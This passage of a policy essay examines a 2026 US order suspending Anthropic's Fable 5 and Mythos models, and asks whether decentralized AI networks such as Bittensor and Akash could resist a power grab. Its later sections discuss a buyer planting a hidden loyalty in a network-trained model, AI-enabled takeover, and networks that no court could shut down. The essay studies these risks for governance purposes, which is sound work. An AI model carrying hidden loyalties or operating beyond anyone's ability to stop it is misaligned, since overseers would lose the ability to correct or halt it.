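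Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. Because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, Anthropic turned both models off for all customers. Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The general public went without Fable 5 for about 19 days.

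Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Cisco and the security company Dragos also kept an earlier version of Mythos that they had been testing. Enisa, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to join Glasswing.

Accounts of the motive differ. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported a concern that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. The government may have had all three reasons.

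The order restricted other people's access far more than the company's or the government's. By Anthropic's description, it applied to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep using the models, and the company kept the files. For two weeks, this widened the gap between what insiders and outsiders could use. A suspension like this might be justified, but it can also create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

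The government's own access is harder to establish. In April the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the earlier version of Mythos, according to TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban*. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5. That dispute was separate from the export order, so the order may not have caused the loss. Reddie reports that government agencies were among those that could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. Some official use was therefore interrupted, but the government could decide which organizations regained access first.

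Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in February, when the government asked it to remove guardrails from its tools. Anthropic refused because it feared the tools would be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. A single company with authority over its model was able to refuse a government. On a permissionless network, perhaps nobody could have refused, since any one willing provider can host an ordinary job. If the model had open weights, the military could also have run it on its own machines.

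### Whether the suspension favors decentralized AI

The investment firm Grayscale argued that the suspension showed why people need decentralized AI. It had made a similar case in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, when Grayscale (2025) wrote that decentralized platforms could "potentially safeguard against monopolistic control". Grayscale had also filed to register a Bittensor investment trust with the US securities regulator, according to its *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving*, so it had a commercial reason to promote TAO.

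In BeInCrypto's *Grayscale Named Its Decentralized AI Pick — and Anthropic’s the Reason*, Grayscale's head of research, Zach Pandl, argues that one government order or lawsuit can disrupt a central provider's service everywhere, while a decentralized network spreads this risk across thousands of participants. He said Bittensor offers "permissionless access to AI resources" and called it "Bitcoin for AI".

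TAO's price rose by about 30%, over five days according to BeInCrypto and within twelve hours of the news according to *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (Jones, 2026). Either way, the rise is evidence that traders expected more interest in TAO, but very weak evidence that Bittensor could replace what Anthropic's customers had lost.

A customer who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched that evening to Opus 4.8, from the same company, or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Covenant-72B was also available, but it resembled a good model from 2023. Customers therefore had substitutes mainly because several companies sell AI, and the best substitutes did not rely on tokens. If Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5's abilities is right, no equivalent was available for work that needed it.

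Pandl's argument would be stronger if a government cut off all the leading American models at once. This is plausible, since Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released the model to a short list of such partners on 26 June, the day the government partly relaxed its order to Anthropic.

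In that situation, a network could host an open model that another company had trained. The order would be hard to enforce against the model itself. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them once they are published. Even if one government shut down the providers in its territory, providers in other countries could keep running the model.

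They could serve only a small number of people, though. If one copy of a large open model needs eight GPUs, Akash's 249 GPUs in mid-2026 could have run 31 copies. Anthropic put Fable's users at hundreds of millions. To serve even 200 million people, each copy would have had to handle more than 6 million. Other networks could add machines, but giving a few thousand determined users access is a much more realistic aim than replacing a major AI service.

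A government could also disrupt Bittensor fairly easily. An order to the Rao Foundation could stop the network's payments, and most contributors would probably not work unpaid for long. An open-weights model hosted in many countries would survive such disruption better than the TAO token, so the case for TAO is weaker than the case for open weights.

Grayscale's argument is about customers' access and does not address what a government does with its own AI. A government that seized a large data center would have both the chips and any model files stored there. People elsewhere could still use weaker models, which might help them defend their computers or organize, but they could not block what the government ran.

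### A wealthy actor buys into a network

Someone who can't take over a leading company might instead try to control a network by renting its machines or buying its tokens. Renting is cheap. Akash earned about $4,950 a day in May 2026 and had about 119 GPUs in use around mid-year, or roughly $42 per GPU per day. At that price, renting all 249 of Akash's GPUs would have cost about $10,000 a day, although prices would have risen as machines ran out.

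The buyer could keep other customers off the network until new providers joined, but couldn't train a frontier model on 249 GPUs. Anyone who could afford a frontier training run would do better to use a hyperscaler.

Buying tokens could give one actor more lasting control. In 2026, Akash's tokens were together worth 68 times the network's trailing revenue, or roughly $70 million to $140 million if that revenue was between $1 million and $2 million a year. A buyer would need only a majority of the votes cast, and many holders might not vote. But a large purchase would push up the price, and long-term holders might refuse to sell. A successful buyer could direct Akash's community fund and change the network's settings.

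Buying a majority of TAO would not give an attacker control of Bittensor's rules, because the Triumvirate holds the upgrade keys. But the attacker could gain control by winning over only two of the three key holders.

A Bittensor subnet is an easier target. A buyer with most of the stake in a training subnet could influence which updates went into the model, and might use that influence to give the model a hidden loyalty to the buyer. If many organizations later adopted the model, that loyalty would matter much more than control of the subnet's GPUs. For now, few organizations have a reason to use a network-trained model for important work, because better models are free.

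Participants could partly defend themselves by leaving and copying the code. If enough participants did so, the buyer's tokens would lose value, so an investor seeking a profit would have a strong reason not to abuse a majority of the tokens. This risk would be less likely to deter a government or billionaire who valued control more than the money.

### Whether many AI systems would deter a power grab

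Buterin and Mathur hoped that many competing systems would keep any one from dominating. This could be a reply to all three cases, even though no network has authority over a company or a government. For many systems to deter a power grab, three premises have to be true:

1. **Comparable capability.** The other systems are good enough that the would-be ruler's AI can't easily defeat or outwit them.
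2. **Independent control.** The would-be ruler can't command, buy or switch off the others.
3. **Ability to act in time.** The people who control the other systems notice the attempt and can respond before it succeeds.

If all three premises hold, an attempt to take control will probably fail, and someone who knows this is less likely to try. But all three must be true, so a person who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three only a 34% chance (0.7³).

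The premise that actors have comparable capability has reasonable support for the leading companies. In 2026, several had models that could do the same vulnerability work as Fable 5, although Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5 suggests that one company can still lead in a dangerous skill. The premise fails for decentralized networks, whose largest training run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to stay ahead, partly because hyperscalers can quickly adopt any training method the networks invent.

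Networks might do better in particular fields. Kryś and colleagues point out that companies and individuals hold far more data than is public, such as conversations and recordings from cars, but don't want to hand it to an AI developer. Training that leaves this data with its owners could use some of it. Kryś and colleagues think this may be an advantage of decentralized training, and it could produce strong specialized models. It is less clear that such models would help anyone resist a coup.

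The case for independent control is weaker than it appears from the number of companies. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's newest models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict its own. The two companies would not have been independent checks on a power grab by that government. A Chinese developer would be outside American control but presumably subject to Chinese control. The companies also share a few suppliers, since five firms own most of the world's AI compute.

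Networks could contribute more here, because their machines belong to many people in different countries. But a network still depends on whoever holds its administrative keys, and it may also depend on a large provider for much of its capacity. Copies of an open model would be most convincingly independent if they ran on machines whose owners don't rely on a common operator.

The first case gives the least reason to think anyone could act in time. The government stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, which shows that an authority can act quickly once it decides to. But it acted after researchers at another company had tested the model, which was public. Outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists, so secret misuse inside a company might go unnoticed for much longer.

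Owners of scattered GPUs would also have to agree on a response. Turning their machines off wouldn't weaken a company that doesn't use them. To help defend a power grid or a government ministry, they would need suitable models, people who knew the systems, and permission to work on them. None of the networks has an arrangement for this, and a token vote takes days. Even with such an arrangement, a capable defender may lose if attacking is easier than defending, as Buterin worries.

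A less ambitious version of the argument is more convincing. A would-be ruler who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with AI would need it to be loyal in many institutions. If the army, the courts and the electricity companies used models from different developers and ran them on their own machines, one hidden loyalty or one shutdown order would affect fewer of them. Many of their tasks don't need the best model available, so an open model from any source could be good enough. The institutions would have to choose different models deliberately, because otherwise they may all buy the same popular one.

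### A network that no one can stop

A network independent enough to resist a would-be ruler could also resist a court with a good reason to intervene. Kryś and colleagues discuss this under the name "shutdownability". Governments may want to halt the training or use of a model that is behaving dangerously or being misused. Open weights make this harder, but running a strong model at scale still requires many specialized chips, which are usually in a few large clusters. A true peer-to-peer network would remove that point of intervention. Long and others in the field recognize the problem, but Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution.

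Rules based on the amount of training compute might also miss a network. They are based on the assumptions that more compute generally means a more capable model and that someone can measure how much a developer used. A law that applied to training runs of more than 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover Covenant-72B, which used about a twentieth of that. A later run might exceed the threshold without any one company having records of the whole run. Kryś and colleagues recommend that cloud providers check who their customers are and share information, but warn that work on such measures is moving too slowly.

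The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier training run, even if the run were split across many sites, so a government would have few companies to watch. Large chip purchases are easy to track, and linking distant data centers requires construction that is hard to hide. Transformer wrote that reinforcement learning might change this because it requires less communication between machines, though Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautioned that the effects were highly uncertain.

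Heim and Pilz are probably right about frontier training for the next few years. Their argument is less reassuring about models that are dangerous but no longer at the frontier, because training them will take less compute each year.

Today's networks are still within reach of the law. Pluralis could have stopped its public run, Covenant AI selected the training settings for Covenant-72B, and a few dozen companies supply Akash, so a court would have someone to order in each case. For the same reason, these networks offer little protection against a determined government. If proponents removed the remaining central points, the networks would offer more protection but would also be harder for courts to control.

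Whether governments should restrict the networks before then depends on how much danger the networks add. Kryś and colleagues don't take a position on whether decentralization is good overall, and suggest comparing its risks with those of existing technology. If network-trained models stay far behind the frontier and defenses improve, intervention may be unnecessary. They also think that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. On present evidence, a rule against training models like Covenant-72B would do little for safety, since stronger open models are already available.

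### When the overseer acts alone

Proponents have a good reply to demands for an off switch, that whoever holds it has unilateral control. Jones described the loss of two leading models in one evening as "the entire argument for decentralized AI". The way the government reached its decision supports this reply more than the jailbreak dispute does.

At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the department had based it on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but an is-informed letter doesn't require their formal approval. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single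 companies.

The office of Rep. Liccardo asked the department for the order's legal and factual basis in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated six days after the order. It also asked whether the department had followed the process of consultation and public notice for controlling new technologies. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, so its power was not unlimited, but both the questions and the reversal came after Anthropic had turned the models off. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the license requirements later.

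Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent and fair process for doing so. An executive order from early June relies on developers to share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. Backing a voluntary arrangement with that warning gives a lot of discretion to the official who decides when to use the tools.

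The reply is therefore a strong objection to an off switch that one official can use alone, but a weaker objection to off switches in general, because a law could require several bodies to agree, as Buterin's proposal for weekly approvals would. For example, the law could give the departments that review export licenses 72 hours to confirm or cancel an emergency order. Those departments all answer to the president, though, so a court would be a more independent check on an order that served the president's own interests.
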